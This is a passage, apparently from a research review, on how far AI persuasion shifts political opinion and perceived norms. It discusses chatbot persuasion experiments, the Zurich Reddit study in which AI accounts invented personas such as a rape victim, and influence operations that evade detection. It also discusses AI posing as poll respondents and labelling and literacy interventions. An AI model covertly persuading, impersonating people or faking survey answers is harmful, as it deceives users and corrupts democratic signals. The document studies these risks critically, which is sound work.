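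The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the overt conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert chatbot shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21. Kalla accepts that AI can persuade people who agree to an open debate, but concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because a chatbot can't force its users into one. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign adverts.

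Similar people changed their opinions considerably after one overt conversation, so fixed opinions can't explain the weak covert effect. Arguments dropped into a chat about something else may do little, or the policy may rarely have come up. If 9.4 per cent of the first group had one conversation as persuasive as the overt one, and the rest never mentioned the policy, the average shift would be 0.094 × 0.36, or 0.034 standard deviations. On issues that people often raise with chatbots, a covert chatbot would still have little effect if passing arguments are weak, but it might have far more if the only problem was that the policy rarely came up.

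The experiment tested one chatbot on one policy, and the chatbot opposed whatever each user already thought. A company with a political aim would push everyone the same way, and could do so on taxes, wages and trade at once. The true effect could also be larger than the estimate. If the groups were equal in size and Kalla didn't adjust for people's earlier answers, the margin of error would be about 0.085 standard deviations either way, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 0.12. Adjusting for earlier answers would narrow that range.

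The gap between the covert and overt effects may also shrink with time. If Kalla surveyed the third group straight after the overt conversation, and about 40 per cent of the overt effect lasted a month, as in the *Levers* experiments, the overt effect would fall to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

Even a shift of one percentage point could matter if enough people used the same chatbot. About half of American adults use chatbots, so if all chatbots leaned the same way on a policy and moved their users by one point, national support would move by about half a point. But rival companies' chatbots are unlikely to agree that closely, and the one-point effect might be due to chance.

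Chatbots seem to persuade even less when nobody has told them to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary informational conversations with conversations in which the model had instructions to argue for a side. The model moved people towards its position when it had those instructions. The ordinary conversations had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to exclude the smallest effect that the researchers had said in advance would interest them. This is evidence against the fear that a model's default politics influences the people who talk to it. It doesn't apply to AI-edited posts, where the lean reaches readers who never used the tool.

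### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Commenters on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView already have the attention of the people they want to persuade. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team secretly ran AI accounts there.

According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), the system guessed some writers' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. It then generated sixteen possible replies to a post, used a language model to compare them, and posted the winner after a random delay. One version used GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas. In four months, the accounts posted 1,532 comments with a median length of 226 words.

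*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the AI accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile when OpenAI had contractors rate written arguments of the same kind. The 98th percentile figure is a ranking among users, so it doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account.

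According to Jaidka and Ahmed's fuller account, the researchers had already finished the experiment when they contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, although people often say that an outcry stopped it and Jaidka and Ahmed's own summary gives that impression. The moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The principal investigator received a formal warning and the draft paper was taken offline, so no published paper supports the ranking.

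Users and moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the AI had invented personal histories. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a comment in which an account described an invented Hispanic wife and her invented family's views on immigration. Other accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that other researchers had studied the risk without experimenting on unwilling people.

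Willison also questions whether the comparison with humans was fair. The instructions he quotes forbade the AI to lie about facts but allowed it to invent a persona with past experiences. Human debaters might also win more often if they could invent personal experiences to suit each argument. Linch thinks the deception makes the study more realistic, because people who run covert campaigns will lie too. Willison's objection is sound for judging whether machines argue better than people, but Linch has the better argument for estimating what a dishonest operator could achieve.

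Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 per cent of the comments claimed an identity or experience for the supposed writer. Counting comments that referred to other people's identities raises the share to 67 per cent, but that category is very broad and includes passing mentions of teenagers or American tourists. About three-quarters of the comments appealed to outside sources, and 93 per cent disagreed with the user or corrected them. Human counter-arguments on the forum were less adversarial and appealed to authority less often. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test which tactics earned deltas, so their analysis can't show how much the invented identities and experiences helped.

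A delta is a public admission, so it is closer to the Overton window than a private survey answer is. But this forum rewards people for changing their minds, so someone who concedes a point about immigration there may still avoid the subject at work.

### Getting voters to reply

Campaigns have to start conversations with voters themselves. In the 2026 midterms, several used chatbots to text voters, ask what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. A chatbot can hold thousands of these conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, used one. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening.

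In one campaign, only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, according to Tadepalli, and of those, 10 to 20 per cent stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Suppose everyone who replied was as persuadable as the people in Kalla's overt conversation. A shift of 21 points among 1.7 per cent of voters averages to about 0.36 points across the whole list:

0.017 × 21 = 0.357

The resemblance to Kalla's 0.36 standard deviations is a coincidence. If only the people who stayed for an hour were affected, the average would be between 0.04 and 0.07 points. The true average is probably between these estimates, because conversations in the contest with human persuaders lasted a median of only 14 minutes. The 21-point figure is also for a policy. If those who replied shifted by 3 points instead, roughly what AI achieved with presidential candidates, the average would be 0.05 points.

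There is no figure for how many voters would have answered a human volunteer, so the reply rate doesn't show that they avoid AI in particular. Another recruitment attempt did equally badly, though. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9 per cent) were willing to talk about politics with an AI. David Rand, who helped to run several of the laboratory experiments, calls getting people to engage "a high bar to clear" in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

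People may also think less of a campaign that uses a chatbot to persuade voters. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them. The study varied whether a person or a chatbot made contact, and whether the aim was to persuade. Participants reacted more negatively to attempts at persuasion and to the use of AI. They were reacting to an imagined message, and people who object in principle may still answer a real one, but the results suggest that a low reply rate isn't the only drawback. A campaign that texts 100,000 voters may win over a few hundred of the 1,700 who reply while irritating some of the other 98,300.

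### AI adverts and the midterm results

Campaigns spent far more on AI-made adverts than on chatbots that argue. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 election cycle, which implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups ran 90 per cent of the adverts.

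One advert came from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. It showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivering some of Talarico's most controversial remarks, partly reworded and sometimes out of context. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says such an advert can leave viewers with bad feelings about a politician even if they know it is synthetic. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks Paxton took an unnecessary risk, because voters on both sides distrust AI and the real quotations would have been effective enough.

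Tadepalli draws a stronger conclusion from the results. He argues that if AI messages were changing minds, there should have been a late swing towards the side that used them. Polls would have missed part of that swing, so Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli adds that campaigns admitted the adverts weren't very effective.

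That admission has some value, but the argument from the polls is weak. Spending on AI adverts had reached $137 million by mid-October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The final polls could already have reflected any effect those adverts had, in which case it wouldn't appear as a polling error. Polls can also miss because their respondents don't represent voters or because turnout is unexpected. Republicans could expect to lose ground at the midterms anyway because they held the presidency, and they might have done even worse without the adverts.

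Other spending was changing at the same time. In the two weeks to 11 October, advertising in Senate races favoured Republicans by $267 million to $196 million, but the gap was closing. By late October, Democrats and their allies accounted for 93 per cent of advertising in Georgia's Senate race and 84 per cent in North Carolina's, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). Ordinary causes, such as this advertising, could have produced a late swing to the Democrats in those states and hidden a small effect of AI adverts in the other direction.

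Party and AI use were also linked, so comparing Republicans with Democrats can't separate the effect of AI adverts from the effect of party. For the same reason, the results can't prove that the adverts caused a backlash. *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Democrats mostly avoided AI adverts and used the Republicans' adverts to argue that the party couldn't be trusted. Many viewers may not have known that the videos were made with AI, since *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos had no disclosure.

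The amounts involved are also too small for this test. Spending on all political advertising in the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, so the $187 million spent on AI adverts was less than 3 per cent of the total. If AI had doubled the effect of every dollar spent on those adverts, that would have been like adding 2.7 per cent to total spending. Nobody could detect that in the results when the polls were off by four points.

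Cheaper production lets campaigns make more adverts, but an AI-made advert can't hold the long, fact-heavy conversations that made AI so persuasive in the experiments. We can therefore learn little from the midterm results about what would happen if millions of voters chose to talk to a political chatbot.

### The reach of AI influence operations

Foreign governments and other covert operators also use AI, and AI companies publish reports on the operations they catch. In its first report, in 2024, OpenAI rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, according to Tadepalli. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because no real people were replying.

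Those scores predate the models that beat champion debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Reports from the past year describe operators using AI to write content quickly and in many languages, and extremist groups using it to expand recruitment. But *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that such cases don't show how effective the influence is. The Latvian study measured how often chatbots cited hostile-state sources, but not how many voters saw the answers.

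Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake social media accounts found by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The accounts opposed export controls and argued that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. He doubts that anyone changed their mind because a stranger's account posted a slogan. He's probably right about single posts, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. If the accounts were meant to make opposition to the controls look common, no single post had to be convincing.

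Investigators may catch the clumsy operations and miss the good ones. Some invented numbers show how much this could distort the record. Suppose 4 of 20 operations succeed, and investigators catch half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, because the successful accounts pass for ordinary people. On average they will catch 8 failures and 0.4 successes, so about 95 per cent of the operations they report will have failed, although a fifth of all operations succeeded. The chance that five reported operations would all be failures is then about 78 per cent. Even if investigators caught successes and failures equally often, it would be 33 per cent. OpenAI's five low scores therefore can't rule out a fair number of successes.

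The Zurich experiment gives this reply some support. Its accounts spent four months in a well-moderated forum, and the moderators learned of the project only when the researchers told them. But hidden success can't explain every absence of evidence. If an operation changed what a whole country thought acceptable, the change would show up in opinion surveys, even if nobody knew the cause. The reply is more plausible for a single forum or a local group, because hardly anyone surveys them.

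### How much weight to give each kind of evidence

Tadepalli thinks experiments are "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, trust the AI by default and, he suspects, don't hold their beliefs very strongly if they are willing to take part. Kalla's results support the point about attention, since the same kind of participants hardly changed their views until a conversation was openly about the policy. The suspicion about weak beliefs is harder to accept, given how far AI shifted the views of strong opponents of legal psychedelics and believers in conspiracy theories.

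Linch wrote his assessment for Forethought, a research organisation, in October 2026, before the midterms and Kalla's experiment. He accepts that AI beats professionals in the laboratory but places its overall persuasive ability between that of a median person and a median professional, because AI persuasion seems to have much less reach and impact in the world than he would expect from professional ability. He trusts this general impression more than the experiments, "with moderate uncertainty", and acknowledges notable exceptions.

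Linch's rating differs from the experimental results partly because he defines persuasion more broadly. He includes attracting attention, building relationships, deceiving people and changing what is common knowledge, while the experiments tested a single conversation on a given subject. A system could win nearly every debate and still do badly on his measure if nobody wants to debate it. His definition suits the Overton window because arguments don't make a position respectable if nobody hears them.

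His evidence for the low rating is less convincing. He relies on a general impression of public life, which would miss a well-disguised operation. Low impact could also mean that few capable operators have tried yet, or that those who did used AI to make videos and slogans. Linch notes that ethical and practical limits stop researchers from getting the most out of the models, so laboratory results may understate how well an unscrupulous user could persuade someone who is listening.

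The field evidence suggests that AI loses most of its advantage when people don't choose to discuss the subject, and that so far few voters have chosen to. It is much weaker evidence that AI would fail if habits changed, for example if people began asking a chatbot about every ballot measure before voting.

### Data that would narrow the disagreement

Researchers could use the chat records from Kalla's experiment to distinguish between the two explanations for its small effect. Participants in the covert and ordinary groups would have first raised the policy before the covert chatbot had argued about it, so researchers could compare those who raised it in each group. A large difference would mean that the arguments worked but the topic rarely came up. Chatbot companies could supply the remaining evidence by publishing how often their users bring up particular political issues.

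Campaigns could test their text messages by randomly choosing which voters receive them, but if the average effect is 0.36 percentage points, they would need survey answers from about 300,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. A cheaper design waits for people to reply, then gives half of them a political conversation and the other half a conversation about something else. At a reply rate of 1.7 per cent, a list of 100,000 voters yields 850 people in each group, enough to detect a shift of about 7 percentage points. Multiplying the measured shift by the reply rate gives the average effect on the whole list, but this leaves out any effect of irritating the people who never replied.

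The useful comparison for AI adverts is between voters in the same race. A campaign could show an AI-made advert in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional one with the same message in others. This would remove the differences between parties that undermine conclusions drawn from the midterms.

Influence operations need a different approach because researchers can't randomise who sees a covert operation's posts. Social media companies could give researchers data on the accounts they remove and on who saw those accounts' posts, as Eady and colleagues had for the Russian accounts of 2016. Researchers could then survey users who saw many of the posts and compare them with similar users who saw few, preferably using answers from before the operation began as well. The surveys should cover perceived norms and what people feel able to say, because an operation that made people afraid to voice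 a common opinion could look like a failure in attitude surveys, in election results and on the Breakout Scale.

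## Do public norms follow messages, or leaders, elections and events?

Chatbots, adverts and fake accounts can send people messages about what others think. People also learn this from elections and court rulings, which are much harder to fake. If people learn mainly from such events what they can safely say, AI content has less power to shift the Overton window than the persuasion experiments suggest, unless it changes what leaders do.

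### One sentence about an election

The best experiment on this question relied on a split result in the 2016 presidential election, when Hillary Clinton won the county that contains Pittsburgh and Donald Trump won the wider metropolitan area. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, recruited 1,600 people from the area in 2018. They told half that Clinton had won the county and the other half that Trump had won the metropolitan area.

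The researchers then offered each participant an extra dollar to authorise a donation, at no cost to the participant, to a group that wants much less immigration. To make the group's views clear, they quoted its founder's call for a "European-American majority". They promised half the participants anonymity and gave the other half reason to think that people nearby might see their names next to their decisions.

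| What participants learned | Donated when anonymous | Donated when others might see |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

The news about Trump had no detectable effect on what people did in private, but it removed their reluctance to donate in public. It also raised their average guess of the share of Pittsburgh voters with anti-immigrant views from 42.6 to 50.1 per cent. The researchers asked for this guess after the donation, so some participants may have adjusted it to justify what they had just done. But another experiment, which directly varied the reported popularity of anti-Muslim views, showed a similar pattern.

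In another experiment, 1,830 Democrats each divided $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave more to people who had donated publicly in a place that Trump had won than to any other donors. Bursztyn and colleagues explain this with a model of what observers can infer from a public act. Suppose 30 of 100 residents are hostile to immigrants and nobody else would donate. Anyone who sees a donation then knows that the donor is hostile. If 50 residents are hostile and 10 others donate to fit in, the chance that a donor is hostile falls to 50/60, or 83 per cent. People therefore face a smaller social penalty for expressing a view that looks popular, even from those who detest it.

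In the Pittsburgh experiment, the election and the message worked together. The election supplied an undisputed fact, and almost two years later participants changed their behaviour after reading one sentence about it. Both versions of the sentence were true, but which one participants read changed the share who donated publicly by 13 percentage points. An AI system that summarises local politics could include the same sentence, so it could shift a perceived norm by choosing which accurate statistic to mention.

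### Court rulings and the reaction to them

Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied the 2015 ruling that legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States. They surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July. Right after the ruling, participants thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage than before and that support would keep growing, but their own views did not change. The shift in perceived norms was still present weeks later, according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017).

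Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck had also run an experiment with 1,673 people. They told some that experts expected the court to legalise same-sex marriage and others that experts expected it to refuse. The favourable forecast increased perceived support and participants' own support. So an invented forecast changed attitudes more than the real ruling did, perhaps because participants answered immediately and heard nothing from the other side. Tankard says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* that personal opinions are harder to shift because they are tied to other views, such as religious ones.

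The 2015 ruling also set off celebrations across the country, and the White House was lit in rainbow colours, so people may have been responding to the celebrations rather than to the court. The 2022 *Dobbs* ruling, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, helps to separate these explanations because most Americans disagreed with it. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues surveyed Americans before a draft of the ruling leaked, after the leak and after the ruling. Between the leak and the ruling, the perceived share of Americans who wanted abortion to be legal rose by 2.4 percentage points among people surveyed repeatedly and 2.0 points in separate samples.

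Although the court had moved against abortion rights, people came to believe that the public was more supportive of legal abortion. Clark and colleagues think people were responding to coverage of protests and to polls showing majority support for legal abortion, which spread widely on Twitter. They had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else in those weeks could have contributed. The court did influence some people directly, since Republicans became more likely to say that it should overturn the earlier abortion ruling.

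If people judge a norm mainly by the reactions they see, an AI swarm could influence them more in the days after a ruling than at other times, though nobody has tested this. The swarm could fake some of the outrage or celebration that people use to interpret the ruling, though not the ruling itself.

### Parties that enter parliament

Supporters of radical-right parties often hide their votes from interviewers. Valentim (2021), in *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support*, uses this underreporting to measure stigma. Post-election surveys record only about 80 per cent of the votes these parties received, and he found no such shortfall for other kinds of party.

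Many countries require a minimum share of the vote for seats in parliament. With a 5 per cent threshold, a party that wins 5.1 per cent gets seats and one that wins 4.9 per cent does not, although their support is almost equal. Valentim compared parties just above and just below these thresholds. For every ten people who had voted for a party, four to five more admitted it if the party had narrowly entered parliament than if it had narrowly missed out. When he compared surveys from before and after the UK Independence Party first won seats at Westminster, the increase was two in ten.

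Parties just above and just below the threshold have almost the same number of supporters, so the difference comes from what happens after a party gets in. Valentim thinks a place in parliament signals that a party is acceptable. The effect was larger among people interviewed longer after the election, which suggests that they learned the new norm gradually rather than reacting to the result. But new members of parliament also appear on television and in the newspapers, so months of coverage may explain part of the effect.

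A television interview can have some of the same effect without an election. Bolet and Foos (2025), in *Media platforming and the normalisation of extreme right views*, had people in Britain and Australia listen to real Sky News interviews with extreme-right activists. In both countries, uncritical interviews made listeners agree more with the activists' statements and raised their estimates of how many other people agreed. In Britain, where the activist was Tommy Robinson, the former leader of the English Defence League, the researchers also tested a critical interview. It was less persuasive, but it still led listeners to think his views were more common.

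This is good evidence that messages can change perceived norms, but it doesn't show that AI posts would do the same. Listeners may have reasoned that a national broadcaster wouldn't interview someone nobody agreed with. If a stranger's account posted the same words, they would have no such reason to think others agreed.

### How normal a party looks

A party's standing also affects how much its extreme statements hurt it. In *Discounting extreme positions*, Balcells, Martínez and vanderWilden (2025) tested this for the radical-right party Vox with 4,402 centrist and right-wing Spaniards. Some read a description of Vox as a party that others shun, and some read one that made it sound normal. The researchers also reminded some participants of the party's statements against LGBTQ people or in praise of the dictator Francisco Franco.

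The anti-LGBTQ statements reduced sympathy for Vox among participants who had read that others shun it. When the description made Vox sound normal, the statements had no such effect, mainly because moderate conservatives did not take them at face value. The statements about Franco did not affect sympathy for Vox under either description. The "normal" description mentioned a coalition with another party, good election results and public acceptance, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of other parties' behaviour.

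Restoring stigma seems to be harder than removing it. In *Re-Stigmatizing the Radical Right* (2025), Balcells, Martínez and colleagues gave 5,526 Spanish adults either a neutral sentence about Vox or one of three short texts saying that citizens, the media or politicians heavily stigmatised the party. None of the three texts increased overall stigma, and the one about citizens reduced it. The researchers conclude that normalisation may be a "one-way street".

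A simpler explanation is that participants didn't believe the texts. Reading that ordinary citizens rejected Vox did not convince them, understandably, since Vox was the third-largest party in the Spanish congress. The texts also contained no figures, whereas in Pittsburgh one specific, accurate fact had been enough. AI accounts that merely assert that "nobody accepts this any more" may therefore have little effect, while a convincing statistic, real or fake, could have more.

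### Hard and soft windows

The simulation study that modelled two Overton windows helps show what AI posts could change. The hard window represents a platform's fixed rules, and the soft window depends on what a person remembers hearing. The default penalty for stepping outside either window is 0.5.

Suppose the hard window runs from 30 to 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a person has recently heard views between 40 and 60. Then an AI account posts a view at 80.

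| Position the person might voice | Penalty before the AI post | Penalty after it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 85 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The post removes the penalty for voicing 65 and halves it for 75, but it can't remove the part that comes from the hard limit. The effect also wears off, because simulated people remember only the last 50 views they heard from others. After 50 more, the soft window shrinks back unless someone has repeated the extreme view. A swarm could keep the window wide by posting that view regularly.

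*Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* also tests whether a platform can prevent or reverse "runaway polarization", in which simulated people split into camps and voice views well outside the hard window. Narrowing the hard window made this 83 per cent more common, because people easily strayed past the tighter limits by chance. Raising the penalty a hundredfold reversed it in 52 per cent of cases, and amplifying influential moderates reversed it every time. Even then, many simulated people still held extreme views but had stopped voicing them.

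The moderates succeed largely because the model defines them as people whom everyone sees as belonging to their own side. Few politicians fit that description in a polarised country. The researchers acknowledge that their results are hypotheses about people. But if real norms resemble the hard window, whose limits depend on courts, parties and broadcasters, AI content would have to influence those institutions to move the limits.

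### What politicians think the public wants

Politicians can't ask every voter, so they rely on letters, consultations and polls. Letters come mainly from people with strong views, so a politician can misjudge the public even if every letter is genuine. If lawmakers mostly try to detect where the window is, as Lehman argues, false signals about public opinion could change what they propose.

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner tested whether legislators can spot machine-written letters. They had GPT-3 write hundreds of letters on six issues, based on letters written by people, and sent about 35,000 emails of both kinds to 7,200 American state legislators. On three issues, they found no detectable difference in how often legislators replied to AI and human letters. On the other three, the response rate for AI letters was 2 per cent lower on average.

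Some legislators said afterwards that they had recognised AI letters because they knew how their constituents wrote, but current models are far better than GPT-3 at imitating a local style. However, a reply shows only that an office thought a letter was worth answering. The experiment didn't measure whether legislators changed their votes or their estimate of public opinion.

Public consultations have a similar weakness. In 2017, bots sent the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, more than eight million comments supporting the repeal of its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Investigators noticed because more than 90 per cent of the comments were duplicates, but a language model could have worded each one differently. The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome, since the commission had proposed the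 repeal before it invited comments.

Polls used to be a safer guide, but in 2025 Sean Westwood, who also worked on the *Dobbs* study, showed that AI can pass as a human survey respondent. A few fakes can matter much more in a poll than on social media, because each respondent stands for thousands of people. Suppose 480 of 1,000 genuine respondents support the car ban. Adding 40 AI respondents who all support it would raise the result from 48 to 50 per cent, and adding 156 would raise it to 55. Fake respondents threaten open online surveys most. A pollster who draws names at random from an official register and interviews people face to face would be much harder to fool.

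A false poll could influence the public as well as politicians. If a politician endorsed a policy because of the poll, the endorsement would be a real public signal even though the poll was false. Researchers have tested parts of this chain, but nobody has tested the whole chain starting with AI-generated opinion. Elections limit how long such an error can last, because fake respondents can't vote.

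### Campaigns that come before the law

Many activists would say that this research starts too late. Courts and parliaments often act after years of campaigning, and an event may only reveal support that already exists. Trump's victory reassured people who were already willing to donate in private, and the voters Valentim studied had already chosen the radical right.

Same-sex marriage fits this account fairly well. Massachusetts legalised it in 2004, and 34 other states followed before the Supreme Court ruled. Anti-gay bias was already falling before the ruling, according to Inverse, even in the 15 states that had not legalised it themselves, so the court can't have started the decline.

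Laws may still have sped up the fall in anti-gay bias. The same research links state legalisation to a faster fall, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*, but can't fully rule out that states passed these laws because attitudes there were already changing faster. In the 15 states where the federal ruling imposed legalisation, bias rose afterwards. Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016) reports no large or lasting backlash among the general public, so the rise may have been local or brief.

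The two accounts are compatible if campaigns change attitudes slowly and events then reveal the change all at once, as the council's survey did in the invented town. AI persuasion could therefore build private support for years with little visible effect on the window, until an election or a referendum made that support public. In that case, researchers who looked only at what people say in public would wrongly conclude that the AI had no effect.

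### Whether anyone can steer the window

Even influential people often fail to move norms in the direction they want. After the Supreme Court restricted abortion rights, Americans came to think that support for abortion was more widespread. When researchers wrote three texts to make the Spanish party Vox less acceptable, one of them made it more acceptable. In 2020, some American activists hoped that demanding to "defund the police" would make smaller reforms look moderate. Republicans attached the slogan to Democrats who had never supported it, and those Democrats spent much of the next two years distancing themselves from it.

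Someone who wants to steer the window has to predict how people will respond to a message, how opponents will use it, and how everyone else will respond to that. People may also overestimate how often campaigns to shift the window work, because they remember the successful ones, such as the one for same-sex marriage, and forget the many that failed.

But the window can move even if nobody can reliably control it. The Sky News interviews raised perceived support for extreme views whether or not anyone intended that. AI also makes it easier to keep trying after failed attempts. If each attempt to shift a norm has a 2 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 87 per cent. But some of the others could backfire, and an operator who can't measure perceived norms wouldn't know which attempts to repeat.

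### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Researchers could test whether the source of a message matters more than its content by giving people the same extreme statement in four forms:

- a post from one unknown account
- similar posts from thirty accounts, all AI-run
- an interview on a national news programme
- a speech by a member of parliament

Researchers would then ask participants what they think others believe and what they could say at work without being penalized. If thirty accounts changed the answers about as much as the interview did, AI could shift norms without an institution's help. If only the interview and the speech had an effect, people would be learning the norm from whoever gave the speaker a platform.

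Researchers could also survey the same people every month, starting well before a referendum or ruling, to see when perceived norms change. If campaigns drive the change, it should begin before the event. If institutions drive it, perceived norms should jump when the event happens and then follow either the decision or the public reaction to it.

To test the indirect route, researchers could repeat the letter experiment with legislators who agreed in advance to receive test letters, then ask them to estimate support for each policy in their districts. If 720 legislators answered, half of whom had received AI letters, and their estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment could reliably detect a shift of about 4 points. Polls of the same districts would show whether the letters made the legislators' estimates less accurate.

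## Can disclosure, training and law weaken the effect?

There is nothing wrong with trying to move the Overton window. Overton's think tank did it openly, and so did the campaigners for same-sex marriage. An objection to using AI to do the same has to be about the methods or about who gets to use it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and impersonation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* try to separate persuasion from manipulation. Persuasion is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them free to judge it. Manipulation is usually covert, often exploits a psychological weakness, and leads people to decisions they might not have made if they had known what was influencing them.

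By this test, a chatbot that discloses it will argue for a candidate is persuading people. Kalla's covert chatbot comes closer to manipulation, even if all its claims were true, because people weren't told its aim. The Zurich accounts on Reddit also impersonated people. A swarm impersonates many people at once, so even sound arguments give readers a false impression of how many people are making them.

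The guidelines also describe persuasion as aligning the interests of both sides, which suits commerce better than politics. Someone who openly asks rich people to vote for higher taxes on themselves isn't manipulating them, even though the request goes against their financial interests. In politics, openness is therefore a more useful test than shared interests.

Unequal access to strong AI is a separate concern. A party could win over more people without hiding anything if it alone could afford the best model, or if the developer refused to serve the other parties. Labels wouldn't help. The remedies would be more like campaign finance rules, such as spending limits or a duty to serve all parties on the same terms. Rich campaigns have always been able to hire better persuaders, though, so AI would enlarge an old advantage.

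### Labelling the machine and labelling its aim

Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether knowing this makes people harder to persuade. In the week before the rule took effect, the researchers had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with GPT-5.6 Terra, which they presented as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They selected policies from the *Levers* experiments on which AI had been fairly persuasive.

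The chatbot had the same instructions throughout, which were to argue with facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal. Only the notice on the screen varied:

| What participants saw | Participants | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 509 | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 494 | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

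The plain label made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, since 98 per cent remembered it afterwards, but it only told them something they already knew. Among those shown no label, at least 98 per cent still realised that they had been talking to an AI, and almost 30 per cent wrongly remembered seeing a label.

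Revealing the aim halved the effect. Participants who saw the longer notice argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it, so a campaign has a reason to avoid such a notice unless the law requires one.

The longer notice may have worked unusually well because it quoted the instruction to hide the goal. A campaign that had to publish its instructions would delete that line, making the rest look less sinister. The experiment can't show how well the notice would work without the line, or whether people would stop paying attention to such notices after seeing many of them. Participants also had to chat for at least two rounds, whereas a voter who reads the notice can leave. The remaining 6.3-point effect is close to the 6.9 points professional canvassers achieved in the earlier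 contest, although the policies in this experiment were easier to argue for.

Earlier work also offers little evidence that plain labels weaken the effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They also cite one by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations had similar effects whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI. Kuckuk (2025) told Vermont legislators that research on labels for AI political content was unclear and the effects small. Labels might do more in a social media feed, where readers often can't tell who wrote a post, but the chatbot experiment did not test that.

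### A short warning about chatbots

Teaching people what chatbots can do is an alternative to labelling each one. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a lesson of a few sentences. They told participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

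In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, the warning reduced attitude change by 48 per cent, with a margin of error from 37 to 60 per cent. It had no detectable effect on people's trust in generative AI. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the AI would argue, but this had no detectable further effect.

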